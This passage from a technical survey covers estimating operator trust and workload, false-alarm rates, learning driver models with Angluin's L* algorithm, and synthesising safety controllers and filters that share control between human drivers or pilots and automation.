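Jeevanandam and Jain tested this on 20 people in the same kind of simulated drive. They excluded three who had not switched the automation on or off during the training part and two who crashed, and they report consistency for 14 of the others. For 11 of these, at least 75% of the later ratings were consistent with the estimated range, and for two, only half were. Judging by the percentages, each person probably gave only a few ratings, so 75% may mean three out of four. Ratings are also more likely to be consistent with a wide range. The range covered an average of 0.4% of the possible states for one person with 100% consistency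 and 38% for another.

The researchers then predicted whether drivers would be using the automation some time later. They compared the set-based estimator with a particle filter, which tracks 1,000 weighted guesses about the state, and with the original model without corrections.

| Average AUC | 15 seconds ahead | 60 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Model without corrections | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Particle filter | 0.72 | 0.76 |
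| Set-based estimator | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The set-based estimator had the best average, but results varied far more between drivers than between methods. At 15 seconds, its median was slightly below the particle filter's. To turn a range into a prediction, the researchers had to assume that every state in it was equally likely, which brings back some of the probability assumptions that the method was meant to avoid. Each update took less than a tenth of a second on a desktop computer, which is fast enough to use while the system runs.

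The automation in these drives never failed, so the data don't cover how trust responds to a failure. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, allowed for different responses to good and bad performance. In their experiment, 51 people supervised simulated robots searching for survivors and reported changes in their trust. The researchers classed about a third of them as pessimistic, meaning that their trust fell quickly and recovered slowly.

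Williams and colleagues fitted models to one session and tested them on the next. The largest error was smaller with personal models than with one model for everyone, and smaller still with shared models for the pessimistic group and a small optimistic one. The personal models may have fitted quirks of the first session, but group size may also explain the result, since the largest error tends to be smaller in a smaller group and the optimistic group had only about four people. Starting a new operator on a group model is still sensible if the system can identify which group the person belongs to.

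### Why most alarms can be false

As with automatic braking, most alarms can be false if overload is rare. Suppose that an operator is overloaded 5% of the time. A detector recognises 90% of overloaded moments (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 90% of the others (its specificity). In 1,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Overloaded | Not overloaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
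| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (about 32%) are correct. Current estimators would often do worse. If sensitivity and specificity were both 76%, the accuracy reached on new people doing several cockpit-like tasks, about 14% of alarms would be correct.

These errors cause unnecessary changes of control. If the 90% detector checks every ten seconds, it gives about 34 false alarms an hour. If the computer takes over a task at each false alarm and returns it at the next check, that adds about 68 changes an hour. In the earlier example, eight changes an hour were enough to cancel the benefit of changing the level. A minimum time between changes would reduce the number, but each false alarm would then leave the task with the computer for longer.

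Designers can require two alarms in a row. If overload lasts through both checks and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm when the operator is not overloaded falls from 10% to 1%. In 1,000 pairs of checks, about 40 double alarms would be correct and 10 false, so about 81% would be correct. The second check adds a ten-second delay, and the system misses more overloads because the chance of detecting one falls from 90% to 81%.

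But the errors are often not independent. Two participants in a study by Booth and colleagues had average heart rates of 146 and 148 beats per minute. A heart-rate threshold suited to the other participants could give a false alarm for these two at every check. If every alarm repeats, whether right or wrong, a second alarm adds no information, and still only 32% are correct. If 60% of false alarms and 95% of correct ones repeat, 43% of repeated alarms are correct. Overlapping windows make repetition more likely because they share data.

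A second alarm is more informative if it comes from a different kind of signal, such as control inputs when the first came from a change in the pupils. Alarms are also more likely to be right if the detector is used only when overload is likely. If the operator were overloaded 30% of the time during a difficult approach, 79% of the 90% detector's alarms would be right. When the evidence is weak, the system can suggest a change of control instead of making it automatically.

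### Consent

In the experiments by Jeevanandam and Jain, volunteers agreed to wear a heart monitor, a skin sensor, a brain-imaging cap and eye-tracking glasses for about an hour. A pilot or plant operator would have to accept such monitoring every working day, and may not feel free to refuse if the employer requires it. The recordings could also reveal illness or become evidence in a dispute about performance. Operators who dislike being watched may cover a camera or take off a sensor, so the system must be able to work safely without those measurements.

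A designer can reduce these problems by starting with data the machine already records and adding body sensors only if they clearly improve the estimate on the real task. Operators should know what the system records, who can see it and how long it is kept. An estimate that controls the automation for the next minute rarely needs to be stored permanently, though accident investigators may want some of the data.

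## Learning a model of how the operator behaves

Predicting what the operator will do next requires a human model, not just an estimate of workload or trust. Designers can write the model by hand, base it on a theory of how people think, fit it to recordings, or extract it by experimenting on a simulated person. For safety, the model most needs to include rare and dangerous behaviour, which each method can miss for a different reason.

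### Where a human model can come from

Rushby wrote his model of a pilot with two mental states by hand. Traffic engineers often use another handwritten model, the Intelligent Driver Model, which is a formula for how a car follows the one ahead. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write that such models capture overall traffic patterns but do not reproduce well how much individual drivers vary and adapt. Experts can also include an operator's errors in a model. Bolton and his colleagues combined descriptions of an operator's task with catalogues of human error, then used model checking to see what could go wrong, though this search covers only the errors in the catalogues.

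A cognitive architecture is a program that simulates human perception, memory and decision-making in general. Researchers add the knowledge for a particular task, such as driving. The best known is ACT-R. According to *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019), ACT-R represents both human abilities, such as remembering and moving, and human limits, such as fading memories. About every 50 milliseconds, it takes in what the simulated person sees, selects a rule that fits, and carries out the next mental or physical step.

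Hajnorouzi and colleagues reviewed several alternatives. CASCaS simulates people in traffic in real time, including forgetting, and researchers have validated it extensively for aviation and driving. SEEV predicts where a pilot or driver will look from how noticeable something is, how much effort it takes to look there, how likely it is to have changed and how much it matters. Changing these four settings can simulate an anxious or bored driver. MAMID adds emotions. Hajnorouzi and colleagues proposed combining several architectures because no single one covers enough of human behaviour.

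A cognitive architecture can predict behaviour in situations that nobody has recorded, and the designer can look up which rule produced an action. But someone has to write the rules for the task, and a simulated driver will never pick up a phone unless one of those rules covers it.

Recordings avoid this problem because they come from real people. In behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from them, a computer adjusts a model π until it imitates the recorded driver as closely as possible. With *N* recorded situations *s*ᵢ and the driver's actions *a*ᵢ, it minimises the average error

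*L* = (1/*N*) × Σ ℓ(π(*s*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the model's action is from the driver's. Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, compared the Intelligent Driver Model with two neural networks trained this way and with a more interpretable model that they also learned from data. Their model predicted drivers' control of the car significantly better than the Intelligent Driver Model did, and about as well as the networks in three of four evaluations.

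A driver model can have a low average error and still make a dangerous mistake. If a driver's attention lapses at one moment in 100,000, a model that omits the lapse has almost the same average error as one that includes it. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) gives the example of a lane-change model that has a small error in distance but wrongly predicts that the driver will hit another vehicle.

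The recordings may not contain the lapse. If drivers fail to react once in 10,000 hours on average, 1,000 hours of recordings have about a 90% chance of including no such failure. Recordings also cannot show how drivers would respond to a warning that no car gives yet.

The remaining option is to experiment on a simulated driver. The experimenter can put it in any situation, however dangerous, and restart it in the same state thousands of times, which is impossible with a real person. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) takes this approach because experiments can deliberately explore rare behaviour that recordings may lack. But they can find only behaviour that the simulator can produce, and they may not reach all of it.

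### Angluin's algorithm on a toy driver

Suppose a simulated driver receives a signal every second, either "close" or "far", and brakes whenever the current and previous signals are both "close". A learning program is not given this rule, but it can restart the driver, send any sequence of signals and observe the responses. From these responses it must build a Mealy machine, a model with a finite number of states in which the current state and the input determine the output and the next state.

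Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, can learn a model of the driver from the answers to two kinds of query. The answer to a membership query is the driver's response to a given sequence. The answer to an equivalence query is either confirmation that a proposed model is correct or a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the model fails.

The learner records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for the signals that the driver has received so far, and each column for what comes next:

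| Signals so far | Response to "close" | Response to "far" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does not brake | Does not brake | State 1 |
| Close | Brakes | Does not brake | New, so state 2 |
| Far | Does not brake | Does not brake | Same as state 1 |
| Close, close | Brakes | Does not brake | Same as state 2 |
| Close, far | Does not brake | Does not brake | Same as state 1 |

1. The learner begins with one state, the freshly started driver, and fills in the top row.
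2. It extends that state by one signal in each direction, which gives the rows "close" and "far".
3. It checks whether the table is closed, meaning that every extended row matches the row of a state it already has. "Far" matches state 1. "Close" matches nothing, so it becomes state 2.
4. It extends state 2 in the same way. Both new rows match existing states, so the table is now closed.
5. It builds the machine. "Close" leads from state 1 to state 2 without braking. In state 2, another "close" makes the driver brake and stay in state 2, while "far" leads back to state 1.
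6. It asks whether this machine is correct. For this driver it is, and the algorithm stops.

If every answer is right, the algorithm always ends with the smallest correct machine. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* proves that the algorithm never needs more equivalence queries than that machine has states, because every wrong proposal reveals at least one more state. In practice, nobody can answer an equivalence query about a complicated simulated driver with certainty, so researchers run many tests on the driver and the proposed machine, and accept the machine if the two always behave the same way.

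### A lapse that random tests miss

The driver might instead have a lapse, in which they stop braking at the tenth "close" signal in a row and do not brake again until a "far" signal arrives. The observation table would stay the same, because its longest sequence has only three signals. The learner would therefore propose the same two-state machine, which would now be wrong in the most dangerous situation.

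A random test finds the mistake only if it happens to send ten "close" signals in a row. Let *E*ₙ be the average number of signals needed for a run of *n*. After a run of *n* − 1, the test needs one more signal, and half the time that signal is "far" and the count starts again. This gives

*E*ₙ = 2 × (*E*ₙ₋₁ + 1),

so *E*₁ is 2, *E*₂ is 6, *E*₃ is 14 and *E*₁₀ is 2,046. A test of 1,000 signals would miss the lapse about six times in ten. Testing programs often restart the system at random too, which interrupts long runs. If there is a 10% chance of a restart before each signal, the average rises to about 4,800. With four equally likely signals instead of two, and no restarts, it is about 1.4 million.

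Once a test finds the lapse, repairing the model is easy. In Angluin's original version, the learner adds every beginning of the failing sequence to the table as a row. The rows for one "close" and for eight now look the same, but adding one more "close" to each gives rows that differ. The learner therefore adds a longer column that separates them, and continues in this way until it has found all eleven states of the real driver. The version in the University of Oxford notes needs at most

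*m*² × (1 + *k*) + *m* × log₂ *n*

membership queries, where *m* is the number of states, *k* the number of signals and *n* the length of the longest counterexample. For this driver that is fewer than 500, even if the counterexample is 2,000 signals long. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) accordingly describes the search for counterexamples as the main bottleneck in applying model learning.

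A guarantee from systematic tests has to assume a limit on the system's number of states, because for any finite set of tests, some wrong machine passes them all (*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, 2026). The W-method, a standard way to generate tests, guarantees that any system that passes the tests is equivalent to the model, provided the system has no more states than the model (*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, 2026). The driver with the lapse has eleven states and the model has two, so this guarantee does not apply.

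Larger test suites allow for a chosen number of extra states. Here the designer would have to allow for nine of them without knowing about the lapse. Trying every sequence of ten signals would certainly expose it, but the number of sequences rises from 1,024 with two possible signals to more than a million with four.

Knowing how people behave can greatly shorten the search. A designer who suspects that drivers tire of following closely can make "close" nine times as likely as "far", and a run of ten "close" signals then takes about 19 signals on average to appear. But this helps only with lapses that the designer already suspects.

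### The simulated driver of Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle

Hajnorouzi and colleagues applied the algorithm to an ACT-R driver following another car on a single-lane road. The car ahead varied its speed, and the driver had to keep a safe distance. To create the driver, they modified an ACT-R model that other researchers had validated.

The driver watches the time headway, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 40 metres is a headway of two seconds. At each step the driver changes the acceleration by

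Δ*a* = *k*₁ × Δ*thw* + *k*₂ × (*thw* − *thw*_follow) × Δ*t*,

where *thw* is the current headway, Δ*thw* is how much it has changed since the last step, *thw*_follow is the headway the driver wants, and Δ*t* is the length of the step. The first term responds to a gap that is opening or closing, and the second to a gap that is too long or too short.

Suppose that *k*₁ is 2, *k*₂ is 0.5 and the driver wants a headway of 2 seconds. If the headway falls from 1.8 to 1.6 seconds over half a second, the first term is −0.4 and the second is −0.1. The driver therefore reduces the acceleration by 0.5 metres per second squared.

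A finite machine cannot have a separate input for every possible headway, so the researchers divided headways into four levels and used these as the inputs. Each output combined the acceleration the driver chose with the sequence of mental rules that led to it, such as attend, read, encode, retrieve and decide. The researchers learned the machine with AALpy, a free library that includes L*, and searched for counterexamples using a random walk with occasional restarts.

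The result was a machine with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each of the four levels in every state. The states are needed because the driver's response depends on what happened before. In the published excerpt of the observation table, a driver who has seen only level 2 responds to level 1 with an acceleration of −3, while a driver who has seen level 1 and then level 2 responds with +2, although the same five rules fire. The previous level is 2 in both cases, so a model that stored only the previous level could not distinguish them.

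The machine's thirteen states are few enough for a program to compute a controller that takes the driver into account, and for a designer to inspect, whereas ACT-R's many interacting parts are hard to analyse directly. The study thus shows that the method can work on a simplified task, but there are several reasons to doubt that the machine is a good model of a driver.

- The learner is deterministic, so the machine always responds to the same history in the same way. If a driver fails to brake one time in a hundred, the machine can record braking or not braking, but not the 1%. ACT-R can simulate this kind of variation, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest using probabilistic or non-deterministic learners in future.
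- The algorithm learned the order of events but not how long they take. The researchers added the timing by hand, based on ACT-R's 50-millisecond cycle and the reaction times they observed in it. The learner could not have discovered, for example, that a driver reacts more slowly after a long time behind the same car.
- The random walk may have missed something. Hajnorouzi and colleagues do not report how many steps it took, and with four inputs a lapse like the toy driver's would be very hard to find. Even unlimited testing would not make the machine exact, because ACT-R can produce behaviour that no finite machine can fully reproduce.
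- No data from real drivers went into the machine or into a test of it. More experiments on the simulator could make the machine a better copy of ACT-R, but they would not show whether people drive like ACT-R.

Another gap is variation between people. In their 2024 paper, Hajnorouzi and colleagues proposed learning from a fleet of simulated drivers with slightly different settings, such as how quickly memories fade. Two such drivers may respond differently to the same signals, but a deterministic machine can represent only one response. Using a fleet therefore requires a different kind of learning algorithm as well as more simulations.

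The choice of four levels is also a compromise. The machine cannot distinguish between headways within one level, even if some are much more dangerous than others. Finer levels would fix this but make rare behaviour harder to find. With eight equally likely levels, a random test would need about 1.2 billion steps on average to produce a run of ten at one particular level.

### Learning a machine from driving records

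Automata learning can also use recordings instead of experiments. *Hierarchical Learning of Generative Automaton Models from Sequential Data* (von Berg, Aichernig and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded motorway test drives to learn how people typically accelerate. The learned model is probabilistic, so it can represent the variation that a deterministic machine leaves out. For example, it might predict that a driver in a given state holds the speed 70% of the time and accelerates 30% of the time (invented numbers).

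Such models become unreliable when there is little data. To reduce this problem, the researchers used what they already knew about the system's modes to split the recordings by mode, learned a separate model for each, and joined the models into one. On artificial examples, this did better than the standard method in at least 90% of cases on every measure they used.

The model was meant to make simulations of exhaust emissions more realistic. Emissions depend mostly on what drivers usually do, so a lapse that happens once in 10,000 hours hardly affects the result. In a safety analysis, though, that lapse may be the only thing that matters. If it never occurs in the recordings, the model has no basis for estimating its probability.

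Hajnorouzi and colleagues object that models like this describe what drivers do without explaining why, but accept that a cognitive architecture may reproduce continuous control less precisely. The two methods are more useful to a designer together. Experiments on a simulator can suggest what a driver might do, and recordings can show how often drivers do it. Recordings are also an easy way to test a machine learned from a simulator. If real drivers regularly respond to some sequence of headways in a way that the machine rules out, the designer has a counterexample without running a random search.

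### Learning what the operator needs to know about the machine

The same algorithm can also learn a model of the machine for the operator. In *Learning System Abstractions for Human Operators*, Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011) used it to find the simplest description of a machine that still lets an operator control it. Trainers could teach from such a description, and designers could use its size as a measure of how demanding the machine is to operate.

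The researchers distinguish commands, which the operator gives, from observations, which are changes that the machine makes by itself and the operator can notice. A description gives the operator full control if two conditions hold after every possible sequence of commands and observations:

- The commands available according to the description are exactly those available on the machine.
- The description allows for every observation that the machine could produce next. It may also allow for some that never happen.

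Their example is a semi-automatic gearbox with eight states, three in the low range, two in the medium range and three in the high range. The driver changes range by pushing or pulling a lever. Within a range, the gearbox shifts by itself, and the driver can hear it. The driver doesn't need to know which medium or high gear is engaged, because the lever works the same way in every gear of that range. In the low range, however, a push leads to medium from some gears and to high from others, and the driver can push again only from medium. The smallest description therefore has five states: the three low gears, one state for the medium gears and one for the high gears.

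To find such descriptions automatically, the program asks whether each sequence of events must be in the description, must not be in it, or is optional. Optional sequences contain observations that the machine never produces, and the program includes them if this makes the description smaller. Some of the results were:

| Machine | States in the machine | States the operator needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
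| Gearbox | 8 | 5 | 0.09 s |
| Air conditioner | 154 | 27 | 6.3 s |
| Video recorder with tape counter | 3,352 | 2 | 0.6 s |
| Alarm clock, larger version | 1,734 | 5 | 31 s |

*A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* (Combéfis and Pecheur, 2009) presents an older method, which merges states that the operator can treat alike. The method was much faster on the air conditioner but could not handle the alarm clock.

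This use of L* avoids the main weakness of learning a model of a driver, which is that random tests can miss rare behaviour such as the toy driver's lapse. The designers have a complete description of the machine, so a model checker can answer each equivalence query with an exhaustive search that covers even the machine's rare states.

If no description gives full control, the learning fails and the program produces a sequence of events that shows why. The researchers demonstrated this by making one of the gearbox's automatic shifts silent. The driver could no longer know which commands were available, because the same audible events could leave the gearbox in different gears. A sound or an indicator light would solve this.

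Full control is a narrow standard. In the video recorder example, nearly all 3,352 states merge into one because every command is available whenever the recorder is on. An operator with this two-state description knows that the buttons work, but not whether the tape is about to run out. A designer who cares about such differences has to add them to the model, for example by requiring the operator to know the current mode.

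Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, extended the approach to a NASA prototype that models part of a Boeing 777's autopilot. The prototype was too large to analyse whole, so they analysed parts of it. One part had 7,680 states, of which the operator needed only 25. They found a potential mode confusion in the part that controls airspeed.

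Even a minimal description may be too much for one person. *Tasks Decomposition of System Models for Human-Machine Interaction Analysis* (Maudoux, Combéfis and Pecheur, 2015) therefore splits it into smaller tasks, each for controlling part of the system. One operator can learn the tasks one after another, or several operators can divide them up.

These descriptions specify what a competent operator has to know, but they don't predict what a real operator will do. Combéfis and colleagues do not model a distracted operator who misses an observation. In the gearbox example, a driver who doesn't hear one shift in the low range may push the lever expecting medium and get high.

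## Checking whether a controller can keep the system safe

With a finite model of the driver, a computer can work out whether the automation can prevent every accident this driver could cause. Controller synthesis does this by treating the system as a game, with the automation on one side and the driver and surroundings on the other. If the automation can always win, the computer also produces a strategy that specifies what the automation should do in each state. If the automation cannot always win, the designer knows before building anything that it needs more power, or that the driver would have to be more dependable than the model assumes.

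### How a safety game works

The designer marks some states of the system, such as a collision, as bad. At each step the automation chooses an action, such as an alert, and then the driver and the surroundings respond in any way the model allows. The automation wins if the system never reaches a bad state. The analysis treats the driver as an opponent, without assuming any intent to crash, because a strategy that works against the worst possible response also works against all the others.

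A state is winning if the automation has a strategy that keeps the system safe from then on, and the winning region is the set of all winning states. *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs* (2013) describes the standard textbook way to find it. The computer starts with all the safe states and keeps removing those from which the automation cannot be sure of staying in the set. If *W*₀ is the set of safe states, the next sets follow from

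*W*ᵢ₊₁ = the states in *W*ᵢ where at least one action leads back into *W*ᵢ, whatever the response.

When a round removes no states, the remaining states are the winning region. Any rule that always picks an action that keeps the system inside this region is a winning strategy. If the number of states is finite, the search must end, because every round but the last removes at least one state. According to *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014), the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

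### When an alert is enough

Suppose that the gap to the car ahead has four levels, from 3 (wide) to 0 (crash). In each step the driver either holds the gap or lets it shrink by one level. The automation can sound an alert or do nothing, and the driver may ignore alerts. The elimination goes as follows:

1. Gaps 1, 2 and 3 are safe, so all three start in the set.
2. At gap 1, the driver can close the gap to 0 with or without an alert, so the computer removes gap 1.
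3. At gap 2, the driver can close the gap to 1, which is no longer in the set, so the computer removes gap 2.
4. Gap 3 goes for the same reason, and nothing is left.

An automation that can only alert therefore wins nowhere against this driver.

Now suppose that the driver always stops closing the gap one step after an alert, and holds it steady for as long as the alerts continue. The driver's next move then depends on whether there was an alert in the previous step, so each gap splits into two states. Of the six states, the computer removes only gap 1 with no previous alert, because the driver can still close that gap during the step in which the first alert sounds. If the automation sounds its first alert at gap 2, the gap may shrink to 1, but the driver then holds it there. The automation can therefore keep the system safe from gaps 2 and 3 even if no alert has sounded yet. At gap 3 it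 can stay silent, because an alert at gap 2 is early enough.

If the automation can also brake immediately, so that the gap does not shrink in that step, it can keep the system safe from any starting gap of 1 or more, even if the driver ignores every alert.

| What the automation can do | How the driver responds to an alert | Gaps from which the automation wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | May ignore it | None |
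| Alert | Stops closing the gap one step later | 2 and 3 |
| Alert | Stops closing the gap two steps later | 3 |
| Alert or brake at once | May ignore it | 1, 2 and 3 |

The level of automation the car needs therefore depends on the human model. If the designer is confident that drivers react within one step, the car can rely on alerts alone, as long as it gives them by gap 2. Otherwise, it needs automatic braking. In the game, a driver who might ignore one alert in a million counts the same as one who ignores them all, because either could crash.

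### Safe, but going nowhere

A winning strategy in a safety game always avoids the unsafe states, but it may still be useless in practice. UPPAAL, a set of tools for modelling systems in which timing matters, comes with an example about cruise control. Once a second, the automated car chooses whether to speed up, slow down or keep its speed, without knowing what the car in front will choose next. A distance of 5 or less counts as a crash. When the automated car chose at random, the chance of a crash within 100 seconds was about 85%. UPPAAL then found a winning strategy, which always keeps the distance above 5, whatever the car in front does.

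But that strategy allows every safe action, including driving backwards or never setting off. The developers therefore had the program learn which of the safe actions kept the car closest to the one in front. This reduced the average distance from 138 to 24 while keeping the safety guarantee. A specification for a real system also has to require some progress as well as safety.

### The controller that Hajnorouzi and colleagues synthesised

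Hajnorouzi and colleagues used UPPAAL to synthesise a controller for their learned ACT-R driver. They built a timed game, whose state includes clocks to represent how long things take. The game combined the driver, the driver's car, the car ahead, errors in the measured headway, a scheduler and the controller.

The controller monitors the time headway and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 30-metre gap that shrinks by 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of 6 seconds. The controller predicts one or two steps ahead and switches between three modes:

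- In nominal mode, the car applies the acceleration that the driver chose.
- In advisory mode, which begins when either measure falls below a warning threshold, the controller gives a hint. The driver then checks the headway again before deciding.
- In intervention mode, which begins at a more critical threshold, the controller overrides the driver and keeps the acceleration between −3 and −1, so the car has to brake.

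The researchers give a headway of 1.5 seconds and a time to collision of 2 seconds as example thresholds. Separate thresholds define when it is safe to return to a lower mode, which can help prevent the rapid switching between modes that a single threshold causes.

The researchers set three objectives. The car must never overtake the one ahead, which on a single-lane road would mean hitting it. It should also reach its destination, and the controller should intervene only when there is a hazard. UPPAAL found a winning strategy, which shows that the whole chain, from a simulated driver to a controller with a proof, can work on a simple task. The proof covers much less than the objectives suggest, for three reasons.

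First, the condition that the researchers gave UPPAAL requires the car to stay behind the one ahead "weakly until" it reaches the destination. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* explains that a strategy can satisfy a weak until by staying safe forever without reaching the goal, so a car that parks and never moves again would pass. The condition also omits the limit on interventions, which depends instead on mode rules that the researchers wrote by hand.

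Second, the car ahead follows a fixed speed profile, whereas in UPPAAL's own example it can do anything its brakes and engine allow. The learned driver is also deterministic, so little in the game is unpredictable apart from sensor errors. The proof does not cover cases where the car ahead brakes harder than its profile specifies.

Third, the learned machine does not capture how the driver responds to a hint, because its only inputs are headway levels. In the gap example, the response to an alert determined whether the automation could win. Here the model assumes that a hint always makes the driver look again, so it leaves out drivers who ignore the hint or hesitate.

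The published sample of the controller's behaviour raises a further question:

| Position of car ahead | Position of driver's car | Mode | Acceleration the driver chose | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 158 | Intervention | 2 | −1 |
| 180 | 165 | Nominal to advisory | −3 | 1 |
| 188 | 175 | Nominal | −1 | −1 |
| 204 | 182 | Nominal | −2 | 1 |
| 204 | 189 | Intervention | 2 | −1 |
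| 212 | 200 | Advisory to intervention | 0 | −1 |
| 220 | 198 | Nominal | 0 | 1 |

The interventions work as described. But in two of the three purely nominal rows, the car applies an acceleration that the driver did not choose, and in one of these it speeds up when the driver wants to slow down. The same happens in the second row, where the controller is supposed only to give a hint. Hajnorouzi and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. A delay between the driver's decision and the car's response could cause it, and the rows may not come from a single run, since the driver's car appears to move backwards between the last two. The car never hits the one ahead in this sample, but the rows do not support the claim that the driver keeps full authority in nominal mode.

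### What happens when the real driver is different

Even a flawless proof would say only that the system is safe if the driver behaves as the model does. In their 2024 paper, Hajnorouzi and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete human model can make an unsafe controller look safe. They plan to deal with this through a loop:

1. Learn a human model from the cognitive architecture.
2. Try to synthesise a controller for the current design variant.
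3. If there is no winning strategy, move to a variant with other actions, such as braking as well as alerts, and try again.
4. If there is one, simulate the controller together with the full cognitive model.
5. If the simulation breaks an objective, feed what happened back into the learning program and return to step 2 with the new human model.

In the gap example, suppose that the full simulated driver stops closing the gap one step after an alert, but gets used to the sound and ignores it after twenty alerts in a row. The learning program misses this habit, so the driver in the first model always responds. Synthesis then accepts a car that only alerts. In the simulation, the gap shrinks to 1 and the alerts hold it there until the driver starts ignoring them and the car crashes. Once the second model includes the habit, no strategy based on alerts can win, because the gap never widens in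 this example and the driver will eventually close it. The designer then adds automatic braking, and the automation wins from any gap of 1 or more.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues have not yet run the refinement part of this loop, so there is no evidence about how many rounds a realistic driver would need. The loop may never finish. Although the number of design variants is finite, there is no limit to the possible corrections to the human model, because no finite machine matches ACT-R exactly. Each new controller can also put the driver in situations that the previous one avoided, which may bring out new behaviour. The researchers suggest stopping when performance is good enough or the results stop changing between rounds. Either rule would end the loop, but neither would prove that the last model is complete. A simulation that finds no violation could still have missed one, as the random tests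 missed the toy driver's lapse.

The designer can also make the opposite error and allow the modelled driver to do things that no real driver would do. Synthesis may then rule out a car that only alerts the driver and require unnecessary automatic braking.

### Warning the driver before the automation loses

When the automation cannot win by itself, the designer can also use the game to determine when the automation should call for help. Li, Sadigh and colleagues did this in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* for a car that must follow another and keep it in sight. A third car may cut in and block the view, and no controller can rule that out.

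The program first computes how the surroundings could force a failure. It then finds the set of moves to watch for that best balances the risk of failure against the burden of making the driver take over. It uses this set to build a controller that meets its specification as long as none of those moves occurs, and a monitor that alerts the driver if one does. The alert must come at least *T* steps before a possible failure, and the controller must keep the car safe for the first *T* − 1 of those steps. In the example, *T* was 1 and the monitor had to watch for three moves.

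The human model is just the number *T*. This makes the proof easy to understand but assumes that a driver who has had *T* steps can handle whatever comes next. The crew of Air France 447 had far longer than the 1 to 2.5 seconds that Li and colleagues cite for drivers' reactions, and still did not recover the aircraft. With a longer *T*, the monitor must also act on earlier and weaker signs of trouble, so it will call the driver more often when nothing would have gone wrong.

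### Using probabilities instead of the worst case

A probabilistic model can distinguish a driver who rarely ignores alerts from one who always ignores them, but a safety game cannot. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) uses a probabilistic model for a surveillance drone. The drone flies mostly by itself while an operator steers its camera and makes some of the route decisions. If a picture is bad, the drone has to circle again. A journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*, followed in 2016.

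In one version of the model, the operator gets a good picture 90% of the time when workload is low and 80% when it is high. After ten pictures, fatigue lowers these rates to 63% and 56%. The combined model of operator and drone has about 60,000 states. The program calculates the plan with the best average result, rather than checking whether the drone can always succeed. To photograph three places, the fastest plan took about 400 time units but entered dangerous zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding those zones completely took at least 1,040 time units. An operator could use such figures to decide how much risk a faster mission is worth. These figures only demonstrate the method, because the researchers had no data on real operators and made up the numbers.

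Feng and colleagues also modelled the operator's route decisions as an opponent's moves, while keeping the probabilities for picture quality. In the worst case, with the operator making every decision at the checkpoints, the expected time rose sharply to about 3,500. An operator is unlikely to choose the least helpful road every time, so a plan designed for that case is too cautious for ordinary use.

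As a compromise, they propose letting the operator's probabilities vary within a specified range. In the driving example, a designer might assume that drivers ignore between 0% and 5% of alerts, and look for a strategy that works for every value in that range. A wider range protects against more kinds of operator but makes the guaranteed performance worse. The designer can then find the part of the range that limits performance most and collect data on that behaviour first. Because human data is scarce, this is better than trying to measure everything, but it cannot deal with lapses so rare that they never appear in the data.

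Other researchers have used probabilistic synthesis to decide how a person and a machine should share control. In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014), the computed policy switches control between an operator and a machine, and the operator can take over only in some mental states, such as when no other task needs attention. The method assumes that a suitable model of the operator already exists. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, instead inferred the person's behaviour from data. Their controller blends the person's commands with its own to meet a safety requirement, such as a maximum probability of collision, while staying as close as possible to the person's commands. They demonstrated it on a wheelchair and a drone.

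### Safety filters

A runtime safety filter needs no model of the operator, because it can replace any command. It checks each command as the operator gives it and changes only those that would make a later accident unavoidable. In the gap example, the filter would let the driver close the gap from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1, and would then brake, which is the winning strategy from the last row of the table.

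Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on a modified F-16 fighter with a human pilot. It needs a model of the aircraft, a set of limits and a backup manoeuvre, which in their main design was a level 180-degree turn. The computer keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft started that manoeuvre now, and calculates the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. The command sent to the aircraft is

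(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup command, with λ = e^(−β*h*),

where β sets how early the filter begins to act. If β is 0.01 per foot (an invented value), the backup command has a weight of less than 1% when the margin is 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% at the limit. The pilot therefore loses control gradually and gets it back in the same way.

In September 2024 the filter completed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the filter held the load close to the 4 g limit, with overshoots of a fraction of a g. The simplified model, which treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind, allowed no overshoot. A proof about a machine is also only as reliable as its model, although engineers can measure an aircraft far more precisely than a pilot's mind.

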